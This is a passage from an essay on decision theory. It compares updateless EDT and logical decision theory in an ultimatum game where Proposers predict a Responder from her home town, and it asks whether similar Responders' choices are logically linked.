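| Updateless EDT | Rejects | Rejects |
| LDT | Rejects | Accepts, unless enough people in the town share her algorithm |

Under updateless EDT, she judges her policy as if she didn't yet know where she comes from. Rejecting low offers is then good evidence that she comes from a town whose people get $5. With either Proposer, a policy of rejecting low offers therefore looks much better than one of accepting them. So a proponent of LDT who accepts that dependence is statistical can still defend rejecting $1, and against more Proposers than before. But that proponent must also endorse taking one box when the predictor only reads a gene, and probably giving up smoking in the lesion case.

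A proponent of logical decision theory who insists on a link between algorithms has to show that the offer depended on the Responder's algorithm. Rejecting low offers earns a Responder more only if enough Proposers respond to her policy. On this view, a Proposer who predicts her perfectly from her home town isn't responding to her policy unless her algorithm is linked to her neighbours'.

In an anonymous experiment, any link has to go through other Responders. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that two negotiators from the same culture might be alike only in how they respond to a low offer. If so, one Responder's decision could count as many people's. But the two might reject $1 for different reasons, one out of anger and the other because she has calculated that it is the best policy. Their replies would then match without either depending on the other's reasoning, and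 if the one who calculates changed her mind, we would learn nothing about what the angry one would do.
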